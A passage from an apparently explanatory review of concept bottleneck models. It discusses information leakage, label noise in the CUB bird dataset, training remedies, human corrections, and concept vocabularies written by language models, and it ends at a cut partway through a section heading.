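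Saralajew and colleagues trained a plain bottleneck model and a CEM on each set of labels. They fitted linear probes to see how much of each model's species accuracy they could recover from its concept scores alone. They also probed the CEM's concept embeddings.

| Training labels | Model | Model's own species accuracy | From soft scores | From rounded scores | From embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
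| Class-level | Plain | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Instance-level | Plain | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Instance-level | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

The CEM's displayed scores cannot account for all its answers. The shortfall is 7 percentage points with class-level labels and 15 with instance-level ones, and most or all of the missing information is in the embeddings. The plain model's shortfall is smaller and harder to interpret, because its label predictor receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that part of it may reflect differences in how the label predictor and the probe learned.

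Rounding the scores makes almost no difference under class-level labels, because 112 yes-or-no values are more than enough to encode the species. The team also matched the CEM's rounded scores for each photograph to the species whose class-level list differed from them in the fewest concepts. This gave the right species for 70.5% of photographs. On average, the closest list differed in only about four of the 112 concepts.

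In the instance-level results, the plain model's concept accuracy was 80%, roughly what it would get by always answering "absent". Given one photograph with a concept and one without, it scored the one with the concept higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet species predictions based on these scores were 58% accurate, while predictions based on the workers' own labels were 37.5% accurate. Much of what the scores contained must have been information about the species that the recorded concepts do not express.

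To find out how it got there, Saralajew and colleagues varied the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a given internal feature. In ResNet50, a standard image network, this area covers most or all of the 224-by-224-pixel image. BagNet, a related design, restricts each feature to a small square patch. They gave each concept its own weights and scored it by its best match anywhere in the image. They trained the networks on class-level concept labels alone, then froze the scores and fitted a probe to predict the species from them.

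| Network | Area each feature can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the image | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels, about 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels, about 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The first step down is the most informative because concept accuracy fell by only 5 points, while species accuracy fell by 29. Most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore apparently came from a wider area of the image than a single patch covers. Results for the smaller patches are harder to interpret because shrinking the patch also removes legitimate evidence. A 9-pixel square cannot contain a wing pattern or a beak's outline, and BagNet-9's concept accuracy is lower than always answering "absent" would give.

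Training BagNet-33 jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, so the species objective had pulled the scores away from the concepts they were named for. Making all concepts share one set of weights lowered both concept and species accuracy, especially in BagNet-33, where species accuracy dropped to 21%.

The third choice concerns how a network computes a score. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the score for concept i is

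sᵢ(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θᵢ

where g(x) is the vector of features that the network extracts from the image, wᵢ is the concept's weight vector, and θᵢ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but a longer feature vector makes all the scores more extreme. In a separate experiment on a standard model, longer vectors went with more concepts at the extreme of their range (a correlation of 0.575). Fixing both lengths at 1 reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that length carried information about the species. The restriction may also have made the model harder to train, since it confines every score to between −1 and 1.

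They treat these comparisons as approximate. The sweep covers seven of the 16 possible combinations of network, weight sharing and training method, and replacing ResNet50 with BagNet may change more than the receptive field.

The most restricted model also matches the 37.5% reference only loosely. Its 43% comes from class-level training, whereas the reference comes from instance-level labels. With instance-level training, the same design reached only 25%. Saralajew and colleagues place both results within a "reference band" around 37% but give the band no fixed limits.

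### Whether a score depends on the right part of the bird

Because BagNet-33 has a restricted receptive field, each of its scores comes from one identifiable patch, and a researcher can check where that patch is. CUB includes the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph, and these positions were not used to train the models. Saralajew and colleagues counted a hit when the patch's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the part named in the concept. They tested only concepts that were present and that the model had detected, on parts that were visible.

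| Body part named by the concept | Hits, class-level training | Hits, instance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Models trained on class-level labels use a bird's head to predict concepts about the rest of its body. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts its wing colour, belly pattern and every other labelled concept. In CUB, the head is often the most distinctive feature. Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut because wing labels vary between photographs of birds with similar heads.

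Instance-level labels do not stop models from matching concepts to the wrong part of the bird. Tails and legs were located poorly under both instance-level and class-level training, partly because they are small. A stricter test compared concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly, and measured whether the image patch linked to a concept was closer to the right part than to its rival. The patch was closer to the right part in 57% of cases with instance-level training and 52% with class-level training, compared with 50% by chance.

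A score named after the wing may actually reflect the bird's head, and the label predictor has learned to use that score as a clue to the species. A birder who corrects the score by looking at the wing therefore gives the label predictor a different kind of information from the kind it learned to use. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, so how much harm this does is unknown.

A second test, which works on any model, blurs the body part that a concept names and compares the fall in the concept's score with the fall from blurring a random area. In the BagNet-33 model with class-level training, blurring the named part lowered the score, which runs from −1 to 1, by an average of 0.44, or 0.36 more than blurring a random area did. The same bias towards heads appeared in this test. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, but blurring other parts lowered the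 scores of their own concepts by only 0.14.

Blurring the named part lowered the CEM's scores by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a random blur would have caused about half of that drop. Yet the model's species prediction changed in 19% of cases. A reader would see almost the same explanation even when the answer was different. The two models' drops are not directly comparable because their networks, image cropping and score scales differed, but the CEM's result is poor even without the comparison.

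Earlier results mostly agree with those of the October audit. Besides the saliency maps of 2021, Saralajew and colleagues describe three later studies. Huang and colleagues checked standard models built on eight different networks against CUB's body-part positions, and most concepts failed. Raman and colleagues masked either the relevant region or an irrelevant one in CUB photographs, and concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points in either case. Jeon and colleagues deleted the relevant region for models that had learned without human concept labels, and the scores kept 87–90% of their value. The October audit also compares class-level with instance-level training, and the comparison suggests that the labels are one cause of the problem.

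A result on backgrounds is more reassuring. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, used a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, in which most waterbirds appear over water. They trained a classifier to guess the background from the concept scores of a model that had learned from the 112 class-level labels. The classifier was right 53.0% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 90.1% in the same test on an ordinary network, so the concept scores contained almost no information about the background. The test cannot detect whether the scores depended on the wrong part of the bird.

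### Whether expert labels do better

CUB is unusual because amateurs labelled a specialist subject. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and checked the ten most common datasets for several kinds of labelling problem. In the table below, "noisy" means the labels contain annotator errors or uncertainty, and "missing" means some values were never recorded. The last row counts as subjective because people may disagree about, for example, whether a texture is blotchy.

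| Dataset | What the concepts describe | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Birds | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AwA2 | Animals | 22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CelebA | Faces | 21 | Yes | No | Yes |
| SkinCon | Skin lesions | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Derm7pt | Skin lesions under magnification | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | Knee X-rays | 6 | Could not check | Yes | No |
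| PH2 | Skin lesions under magnification | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DTD | Textures | 4 | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means only that a dataset has the problem, however common or rare, so the table can't be used to rank the datasets by quality. It does suggest that using expert annotators only partly solves these problems. The SkinCon paper's title describes the dataset as "densely annotated by domain experts", yet its labels are still noisy and subjective. Derm7pt and PH2 do better in the table, though identifying diagnostic patterns in a magnified skin lesion is still partly a matter of judgment.

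Values are missing in CUB when a worker could not see the relevant part of the bird, whereas in CheXpert they are missing when a finding is "not mentioned", which suggests that the labels record what a radiologist wrote. A finding can be visible on an X-ray without appearing in the report, so treating "not mentioned" as "absent" would introduce errors even if every report were accurate.

Experts labelled the knee X-rays, but not every feature had more than one reader. According to Koh and colleagues, two expert readers graded the severity of arthritis in each X-ray, and a third settled certain kinds of disagreement. Two readers also assessed the narrowing of the joint, but only one assessed the remaining features, including the bone spurs. Eight of the ten concepts in their model therefore rest on a single opinion, as every original CUB label does, although here the opinion is a radiologist's.

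Many of the knee labels are also assumptions. Apart from joint narrowing, the readers assessed these features only in people who had reached at least grade 2 on the original five-level scale, in either knee, at some point in the study. Researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, reasoning that people without arthritis would not have its signs. Those zeros come from the severity grade, which the model has to predict. They also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. Although the knee labels are instance-level, the answer determined these concepts for these patients, as it did in CUB's class-level labels.

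Shin and colleagues used 22 of the 48 concepts in SkinCon, where experts labeled each image individually, to predict whether a lesion was benign or malignant. After they corrected every concept, the error was still about 29%, averaged over the two classes so that guessing would give 50%. On CUB, correcting every concept brought the error to zero. The bird labels look better by this measure only because each species has its own list of values, which a label predictor can learn as a code for that species. In SkinCon, two lesions with the same expert labels can have different diagnoses, and Shin and colleagues suspect that the limited set of concepts is part of the reason.

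## What do wrong concept labels do to the model?

Some concept labels will be wrong whoever records them. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage such errors do by adding their own. They took CUB's class-level labels as correct and randomly flipped a share of them between "present" and "absent", with every label equally likely to flip regardless of the concept or photograph. They then trained each bottleneck model's concept predictor and linear label predictor separately, both on corrupted labels.

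| Flip rate | Concept accuracy | Wrong concepts per photo, of 112 | Concept alignment | Species accuracy | Species accuracy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 4 | 84.3% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 7 | – | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 9 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 12 | – | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 16 | 58.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The third column follows from the second by multiplication. Concept alignment measures how well the model's internal representation groups photographs that share a concept.

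With 10% of concept labels flipped, concept accuracy falls by less than 3 points, but species accuracy falls by almost 17. Wrong species labels matter far less. When Park and colleagues also corrupted the species labels, the models did barely worse than with wrong concept labels alone.

The last column shows that later corrections cannot fully undo the damage. At a 40% flip rate, a model given the right value of every concept still classifies fewer species correctly than the clean model does without corrections. This is because the label predictor learned from concept lists in which about 45 of the 112 entries were wrong. For Le Conte's sparrow, informative concepts such as "grey back" lost nearly all their weight, while irrelevant ones gained weight.

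### Why a few more wrong concepts cost so much

Suppose two species' lists differ in ten concepts, and each photograph is assigned to the list it matches better. If each concept were wrong 14.6% of the time (about 16 mistakes in 112), independently of the others, the chance of assigning a photograph to the wrong species would be below 1%, because at least five of the ten concepts would have to be wrong.

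In practice, the mistakes are concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if it loses more accuracy than the average concept, and about 23% of the concepts are susceptible. At a 40% flip rate, the concept predictor was right 39.6% of the time on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% of the time on the rest, so nearly all of the 16 mistakes fall on about 26 concepts. If the ten concepts that separate the two species were all susceptible, the chance of the predictor getting five or more of them wrong would be above 80%.

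The label predictor also depends heavily on the susceptible concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all in this group.

Park and colleagues suspect that susceptible concepts are the more ambiguous ones, and they found that similar concepts were susceptible each time they repeated the random flipping. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the concept predictor became biased towards predicting "absent". It would then miss many of the concepts a bird has, which are the most useful for identifying the bird, but make few errors on the concepts the bird lacks. About a fifth of CUB's class-level labels are "present", which is close to the share of concepts that are susceptible.

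A linear label predictor makes such clusters worse because an error in a heavily weighted concept can outweigh many correct scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares a linear predictor with one that stores a typical list of concept values for each class and picks the class whose list is closest to the predicted values. When noise corrupted some of the predicted concepts at test time, both lost accuracy, but the linear predictor lost more on every dataset.

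### What flips do to a rare concept

Random flips hit rare concepts hardest. Suppose 50 photographs in 1,000 show a concept and annotators get 20% of the labels wrong. Of the 50 true cases, 40 keep the label "present". Of the 950 photographs without the concept, 190 gain it. The training set now has 230 "present" labels, and only 40 of them, about 17%, are true. In general, if a share p of photographs show the concept and γ is the flip rate, the share of "present" labels that are true is

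p(1 − γ) / [ p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)γ ]

For a concept found in half the photographs, the same 20% flip rate leaves 80% of the "present" labels true.

A network can still learn from such labels, because "present" remains much more common on photographs that show the concept (80%) than on those that don't (20%). But it needs enough photographs for the errors to average out, and CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. If a concept is the same in all 30, the chance that most of its labels are wrong is about 0.005% at a 20% flip rate, 0.6% at 30% and 10% at 40%. The increase between 30% and 40% probably helps explain why species accuracy collapses in that range.

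### Good answers from bad concepts

Park and colleagues also compared training methods and added AwA2, a set of 37,322 animal photographs with 50 classes and 85 concepts. The table gives the results at a 40% flip rate.

| Training | CUB, concept accuracy | CUB, task accuracy | AwA2, concept accuracy | AwA2, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |
| Sequential | 85.4% | 6.1% | 75.3% | 70.1% |
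| Joint | 57.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 81.7% |

Joint training gives by far the highest task accuracy but the lowest concept accuracy. On CUB, its concept accuracy is well below the roughly 80% that a model would get by always answering "absent", yet it identifies half the birds correctly. Park and colleagues did not measure leakage in these models, but it is hard to see how such inaccurate concept scores could support the answers through their stated meanings. A developer who checked only task accuracy would choose the joint model and might never notice that its explanations were nearly worthless.

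The gap between independent and sequential training on AwA2 probably has a different cause. With 40% of labels flipped, a well-trained concept predictor should output about 0.6 for "present" and 0.4 for "absent". Only the sequential label predictor was trained on such scores.

### Training that resists wrong labels

Park and colleagues' remedy during training is sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing method that looks for model weights w whose loss L stays low even when the weights shift slightly:

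min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

At each step, training temporarily moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. An analysis of a simplified two-layer network showed that this acts like a penalty on large weights and activations, which makes individual wrong labels harder to memorise.

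On CUB, the method raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at a 20% flip rate, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. With no flips, it raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0%, a bigger gain than at either noise level. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better training in general. Gains at the 20% flip rate were larger with other networks, including a rise from 31% to 47% for a vision transformer.

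Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the concept loss instead. They adapt a method for training language models on pairs of answers, where people have said which answer they prefer. For each concept, the model draws a value c′ at random from its own predicted probabilities. Training then assumes only that the recorded label c is better than c′, which is a weaker claim than that c is correct. The loss is

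−E[ log σ( log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(c′|x) / π₀(c′|x) ) ) ]

where π(c|x) is the probability the model gives to c for input x, π₀ is a prior and σ is the logistic function. In most of their experiments the prior treats "present" and "absent" alike. If the model happens to draw the recorded label, the loss is then a constant and that label teaches it nothing on that pass. If it draws the other value, the loss is −log π(c|x), the same as in ordinary training.

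On average, this multiplies a label's usual influence, 1 − π(c|x), by the chance of drawing the other value, which is also 1 − π(c|x).

| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Influence in ordinary training | Influence with the preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the training signal no more under this loss than under the ordinary one. The proof offers limited reassurance because the loss also weakens correct labels. A wrong label keeps nine-tenths of its influence when the model gives it a very low probability, while a correct label that already has a high probability keeps only a tenth. The loss may help mainly by weakening a wrong label once the model has partly learned it, which would slow memorisation.

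The preference loss also makes models less confident. If a concept is present but 20% of its labels are wrong, ordinary training settles at a score of 0.8, while training with the preference loss settles at about 0.67.

The experimental results are stronger than the proof. In one test on CUB, the team altered labels within groups of related concepts, mimicking errors such as an annotator calling a red wing brown. Both models were trained jointly. The ranking score is the probability that a photograph with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

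| Chance of altering a group | Ordinary loss, species accuracy | Ordinary loss, ranking score | Preference loss, species accuracy | Preference loss, ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 0.937 | 80.0% | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 0.914 | 79.6% | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 0.851 | 79.3% | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 0.757 | 78.4% | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 0.652 | 78.0% | 0.695 |

The preference loss is better in every row and adds only about 5% to training time. But at the highest noise level, species accuracy drops by 2 points, while the ranking score falls most of the way to chance. As in Park and colleagues' joint models, noise harms the answers far less than the concepts. On clean data, the preference loss doesn't always improve the concepts. On the CelebA faces, it raised task accuracy from 28.3% to 31.0% but lowered the ranking score from 0.873 to 0.857.

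### Correcting the least certain concepts first

Park and colleagues found that correcting the susceptible concepts works best, but identifying them requires a second model trained on clean labels. As a substitute they rank concepts by entropy, which is highest when a score is near 0.5:

H(ĉ) = −ĉ log ĉ − (1 − ĉ) log(1 − ĉ)

The table shows species accuracy on CUB before and after ten simulated corrections.

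| Training | Order of correction | 20% flips, before | 20% flips, after | 40% flips, before | 40% flips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 50.3% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary | Least certain first | 50.3% | 82.0% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Sharpness-aware | Random | 54.2% | 65.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Sharpness-aware | Least certain first | 54.2% | 85.1% | 5.0% | 12.4% |

When 20% of the concept labels are wrong, the choice of concepts matters much more than the training method, but at 40% neither is enough to fix the model. The gains at 20% also depend on the person correcting the concepts always supplying the class-level value. Shin and colleagues saw no such gain in models trained without majority voting.

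### How real mistakes differ from random flips

A network can learn despite random label flips more easily than despite most labeling errors, because the flips follow no pattern and their effect shrinks as more photographs are added. But a worker who calls rufous bellies red will do so repeatedly, and the network learns the mistake as if it were the concept. It then gives wrong scores with confidence, so a method that corrects uncertain scores first will reach these last. Concept accuracy won't reveal the mistake if the test labels contain it too. VLMs that misread a concept in the same way across many images create the same problem.

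In the October audit of CUB, the workers' labels disagreed with the class-level labels almost as often as randomly flipped labels do at a 20% flip rate, which allows a rough comparison. Models trained on the randomly flipped labels matched 91.6% of the class-level labels, while the audit's plain model, trained on the workers' labels, matched 84%. The networks differed, and not every disagreement was a mistake, but we would expect this gap if human disagreements average out less well than random flips.

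Researchers have also tested more realistic noise. Park and colleagues flipped neighbouring concepts together, scrambled labels within groups such as wing colour, and, in a separate test, corrupted concepts only where the species label was also wrong. At high noise levels, flipping neighbours or scrambling groups lowered concept accuracy slightly more than independent flips did, but the results were otherwise similar. Penaloza and colleagues used CUB's certainty ratings, flipping 10% of the labels with the highest rating and up to 40% of those with the lowest. In that test, the preference loss raised species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%. The errors in all these schemes are still random, so none reproduces an annotator who makes the same mistake every time.

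### When the person correcting the model is wrong or unsure

Mistaken corrections do more harm to a model trained on wrong concept labels. When Park and colleagues deliberately gave their models wrong concept values, the models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few of them, while those trained on flipped labels lost considerably more even from slight errors.

One response is to let the model decide when to ask. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept predictor a third option besides "present" and "absent", which is to pass the question to a person. The label predictor can pass on the final answer too. A wrong answer costs 1 whoever gives it, and asking costs an extra λ, so asking is worthwhile when

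λ + chance the person is wrong < chance the model is wrong

If the penalty for deferring to a person is λ = 0.05 and that person is right 80% of the time, the model should defer only when its own chance of error exceeds 25%. The team tested the design on synthetic data with simulated people who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. When the penalty was close to zero, the system could pass every final answer to the person. The method also needs examples of people's answers during training, and its estimates may be wrong for a new person who makes different kinds of mistakes.

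People are often unsure rather than wrong, for example when a bird's tail is out of view. A bottleneck model can accept a probability as a correction. In the sparrow example, a birder who is 70% sure of the striped chest would enter 0.7 instead of 1, and the probability of Savannah would rise to 0.75 instead of 0.88.

In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, Collins and colleagues found that even mild uncertainty in corrections made them much less useful to models trained on definite labels. Training on probabilities restored some of the benefit, as long as the training labels were not too uncertain.

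Turning a person's doubt into a number is also difficult. The workers who labeled CUB could say they were "probably" right, but nobody knows what probability they had in mind, and Collins and colleagues found that the value chosen for "probably" sometimes changed species accuracy dramatically. Spreading the doubt over every bill shape also made corrections less useful, since a worker unsure whether a bill is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded.

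Asking for probabilities directly solves only part of this problem. The 89 crowd workers who gave them tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. A few workers' stated confidence was a very poor guide to how often they were right. Comparing the workers' answers with the reference answers is approximate, because the reference answers were averages over each species.

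Real users seem able to find many of the model's mistakes. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, participants mainly changed concepts that the model had detected incorrectly. When the model misclassified an email, participants who could see its concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

But people also change concepts for reasons other than correcting errors. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that experts' interventions were split almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features. Lay participants with an accurate model mostly made adjustments, apparently to learn how it behaved. Penaloza and colleagues propose collecting users' interventions as new training labels, but a user who switches off "striped chest" to see what happens would add a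 wrong label to the next training set.

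## How do language models write a concept vocabulary?

CUB's concepts came from an existing bird identification tool, but most classification tasks have no such tool. Since 2022, many developers have asked a language model to list the concepts instead. In two influential early methods, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, writes phrases about every class, and CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each image. The methods differ mainly in how they cut the phrases down to a vocabulary.

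### Three prompts and five filters

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave GPT-3 three prompts for each class, which asked for

- the features that matter most when identifying a member of the class
- the things that usually appear near it
- the broader categories that include it

Each prompt included two finished examples to show the format, and the team ran each prompt twice because GPT-3's answers vary. For CUB, they used only the first prompt, which is about the bird and not its surroundings.

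Five filters then shorten the pooled list. Several rely on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network assigns to a phrase or image. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The table shows how the filters reduce the list from 177 phrases to 142 for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, horses and trucks.

| Filter | What it deletes | Examples from CIFAR-10 | Phrases left |
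|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Phrases over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | Phrases with a similarity above 0.85 to any class name | "a cat", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Phrases with a similarity above 0.9 to another phrase | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Presence | Phrases whose five best images have a low average CLIP score | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
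| Learnability | Phrases whose trained scores do not follow CLIP's closely enough | "a wheel", "a house", "a bed" | 142 |

The length filter keeps explanations readable, but length has little to do with usefulness. One of the three phrases it deleted described feet with two toes pointing forward and two backward, which some birds have. In the paper's sample list for "scuba diver", the filter would delete the phrase about the mask and breathing apparatus and keep "flippers".

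The class-name filter prevents explanations such as "this is a car because it is a car". Without any filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" went to "cars", "car" and "a car". But the filter compares whole phrases, so part of a name can get through. In one CUB explanation, the main reason for answering "red-headed woodpecker" is "a red head", which is a visible feature of the bird but also repeats half of its name.

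The duplicate filter correctly treats "the ocean" and "the sea" as one concept. But it also deleted "large, bulging eyes" as too similar to "large eyes", though bulging eyes might help distinguish frogs from other animals.

The presence filter is meant to remove things the images don't show, but it removed "legs" for CIFAR-10, which has many images of horses, deer and dogs. The filter only measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase. A weak response may mean that the thing is absent or that CLIP is bad at recognising it in small pictures. The filter can also keep a phrase for something absent if CLIP responds strongly to a few images that don't show it.

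The learnability filter runs after Oikarinen and colleagues have trained the concept predictor to reproduce CLIP's scores. It computes

s = cos( q̄³, p̄³ )

where q holds the predictor's scores for one phrase on a set of validation images and p holds CLIP's scores for the same images. The bars mark scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and cubing gives the highest-scoring images most of the influence. A phrase with s below 0.45 goes. The test compares the concept predictor with CLIP and not with the truth, so a concept that CLIP misreads in a consistent way will pass.

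The filters don't check whether a phrase is true of its class, and they can't add a concept that GPT-3 left out. Task accuracy doesn't show whether the filtering worked, either. On CIFAR-10, the model was right 86.3% of the time with all five filters and 86.6% with none. When the team generated the ImageNet vocabulary a second time, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the explanations for the same images used some different concepts.

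### One bird from prompt to final list

The other early method, LaBo, generates far more text and then selects from it. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in enough detail to follow one species, the horned lark, through the process.

GPT-3 first receives five prompts, which request descriptions of what the horned lark looks like and of its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. For specialised datasets, the prompts include the category after the class name, here "bird". Without the category, a prompt about a flower called "bishop of Llandaff" produced text about bishops. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents.

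A smaller language model then splits the sentences into short phrases. For example, it should extract "brown" and "white chest" from "The hen is brown and has a white chest". Yang and colleagues trained the model on 500 sentences they had split by hand.

The next step removes class names. If a phrase contains "horned lark", the program replaces the name with "bird". If a phrase contains both words in a different order, the program deletes the phrase, but it keeps a phrase with only "horn" in it.

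The final step selects 50 phrases for each class, balancing two quantities. Discriminability measures how strongly CLIP associates a phrase with a few classes and not the rest. For each class y, the program averages CLIP's scores for phrase c over the training images, then divides by the total over all classes to get a share p(y|c). The discriminability is

D(c) = Σ_y p(y|c) log p(y|c)

A higher D is better. If there were only three species, a phrase with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have D = −0.64, while a phrase that fits all three equally, such as "has feathers", would have D = −1.10.

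Coverage measures how well the selected set C represents the full set of candidates S for that class:

coverage(C) = Σ_{s in S} max_{c in C} cos(s, c)

Each candidate phrase adds to the coverage score its similarity to the closest selected phrase. If the set already contains a phrase about the lark's horns, a second one adds little coverage, but a first phrase about its belly adds a lot. The program builds the set one phrase at a time, each time adding the phrase that most increases a weighted sum of discriminability and coverage.

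After training, the three phrases with the largest weights for the horned lark were

1. "black line running through yellow face"
2. "head is black with a white horn on each side"
3. "black horn on each side of their head"

All three phrases describe parts that a birder could check, but the last two contradict each other. The real bird has two small black tufts of feathers, so the second phrase is wrong. Discriminability could not reveal the error, because it depends only on CLIP's scores, and CLIP may give photographs of horned larks a high score for almost any phrase about a bird with horns. Coverage discourages near-duplicates but does not forbid them. The label-free method would have deleted all three phrases, including the two good ones, because they are longer than 30 characters.

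Careful selection of phrases helps accuracy mainly when training images are scarce. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.0% accuracy with one image per class, compared with 59.2% for phrases picked at random from the same candidates. With all the training images, the figures were 85.7% and 85.1%.

### Faults that survive

The published lists from both methods contain several kinds of bad concept.

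| Fault | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Not visible | "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" | Arctic tern |
| Irrelevant | "large bed in the back for carrying cargo" | Horse |
| False | A scientific name that belongs to the dandelion | Barberton daisy |
| Nearly the class name | "cars" | Automobile |
| Duplicated | Two phrases about horns | Horned lark |
| True of only some members | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | Probably deer |
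| Missing | Whatever separates a barn spider from a European garden spider | Both spiders |

"Cars" and the white spots come from the label-free method's list before filtering. The phrases about the tern, horse, daisy and lark were each among the three most heavily weighted for its class in LaBo's finished models.

CLIP can compare any text with any image, so it gives a score even to a concept that nobody can see. The label predictor can then use "breeds in Greenland" to identify terns, although a birder cannot confirm or correct that score by looking at the photograph. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* warns that irrelevant or non-visual concepts can survive filtering and affect a model's decisions.

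The phrase about a cargo bed was linked to the horse class for a different reason. LaBo pools the phrases from all classes, and the label predictor can give any phrase weight for any class. GPT-3 probably wrote this phrase about trucks, and training gave it weight for horses.

GPT-3 describes the typical member of a class without access to the individual images, so its phrases can be true of the class but not of every image in it. CUB's class-level labels have the same problem.

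Missing concepts are the hardest fault to notice, because reading the list doesn't reveal them. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts but still lacked some it needed to tell closely related species apart. They suspect that the patterns on certain snakes are too fine to put into words. Fixing this means adding concepts and retraining. They suggest having a human expert work with the language model, and advise using human concept labels where these exist in specialised fields such as medicine.

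### What people thought of the concepts

Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the five LaBo concepts with the largest weights for each of 20 classes per dataset. Factuality is the share of ten photographs of the class that workers said the concept described. Groundability is the same share for the ten images that CLIP scored highest for that concept.

| How the 50 phrases were chosen | CUB, factuality | CUB, groundability | All 11 datasets, factuality | All 11 datasets, groundability |
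|---|---|---|---|---|
| By discriminability and coverage | 28.0% | 15.6% | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| At random from the candidates | 23.1% | 23.1% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

A heavily weighted bird concept therefore fitted fewer than three in ten photographs of its own species. Among the images that CLIP ranked as the best matches, it fitted about one in six. Across all the datasets, the workers judged 4.8% of concepts non-visual and 8.0% nonsensical, and 10.2% used words they did not know. Yang and colleagues describe their vocabularies as largely understandable, visual and factual, but the figures support "understandable" and "visual" much better than "factual".

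The workers may be responsible for some of the low scores, since they were not bird experts and two workers judging the same concept agreed only about 70% of the time. But this doesn't easily explain why selection made groundability worse, since workers judged both sets of phrases. Yang and colleagues think that selection favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise. Alternatively, choosing phrases by their CLIP scores may favour phrases that CLIP responds to for the wrong reason.

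Oikarinen and colleagues got better ratings with an easier test. Crowd workers saw the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts and rated how well the phrase matched them as a group. The average was 3.91 out of 5, against 3.65 for an ordinary network's units, which software had named after training. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, and their averages were 3.66 for the concepts and 3.30 for the ordinary units. Both sets of ratings cover only the ten best images, so they are weak evidence of how well the phrase fits the thousands of others on which the model also uses the concept.

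### Letting the data reject a concept

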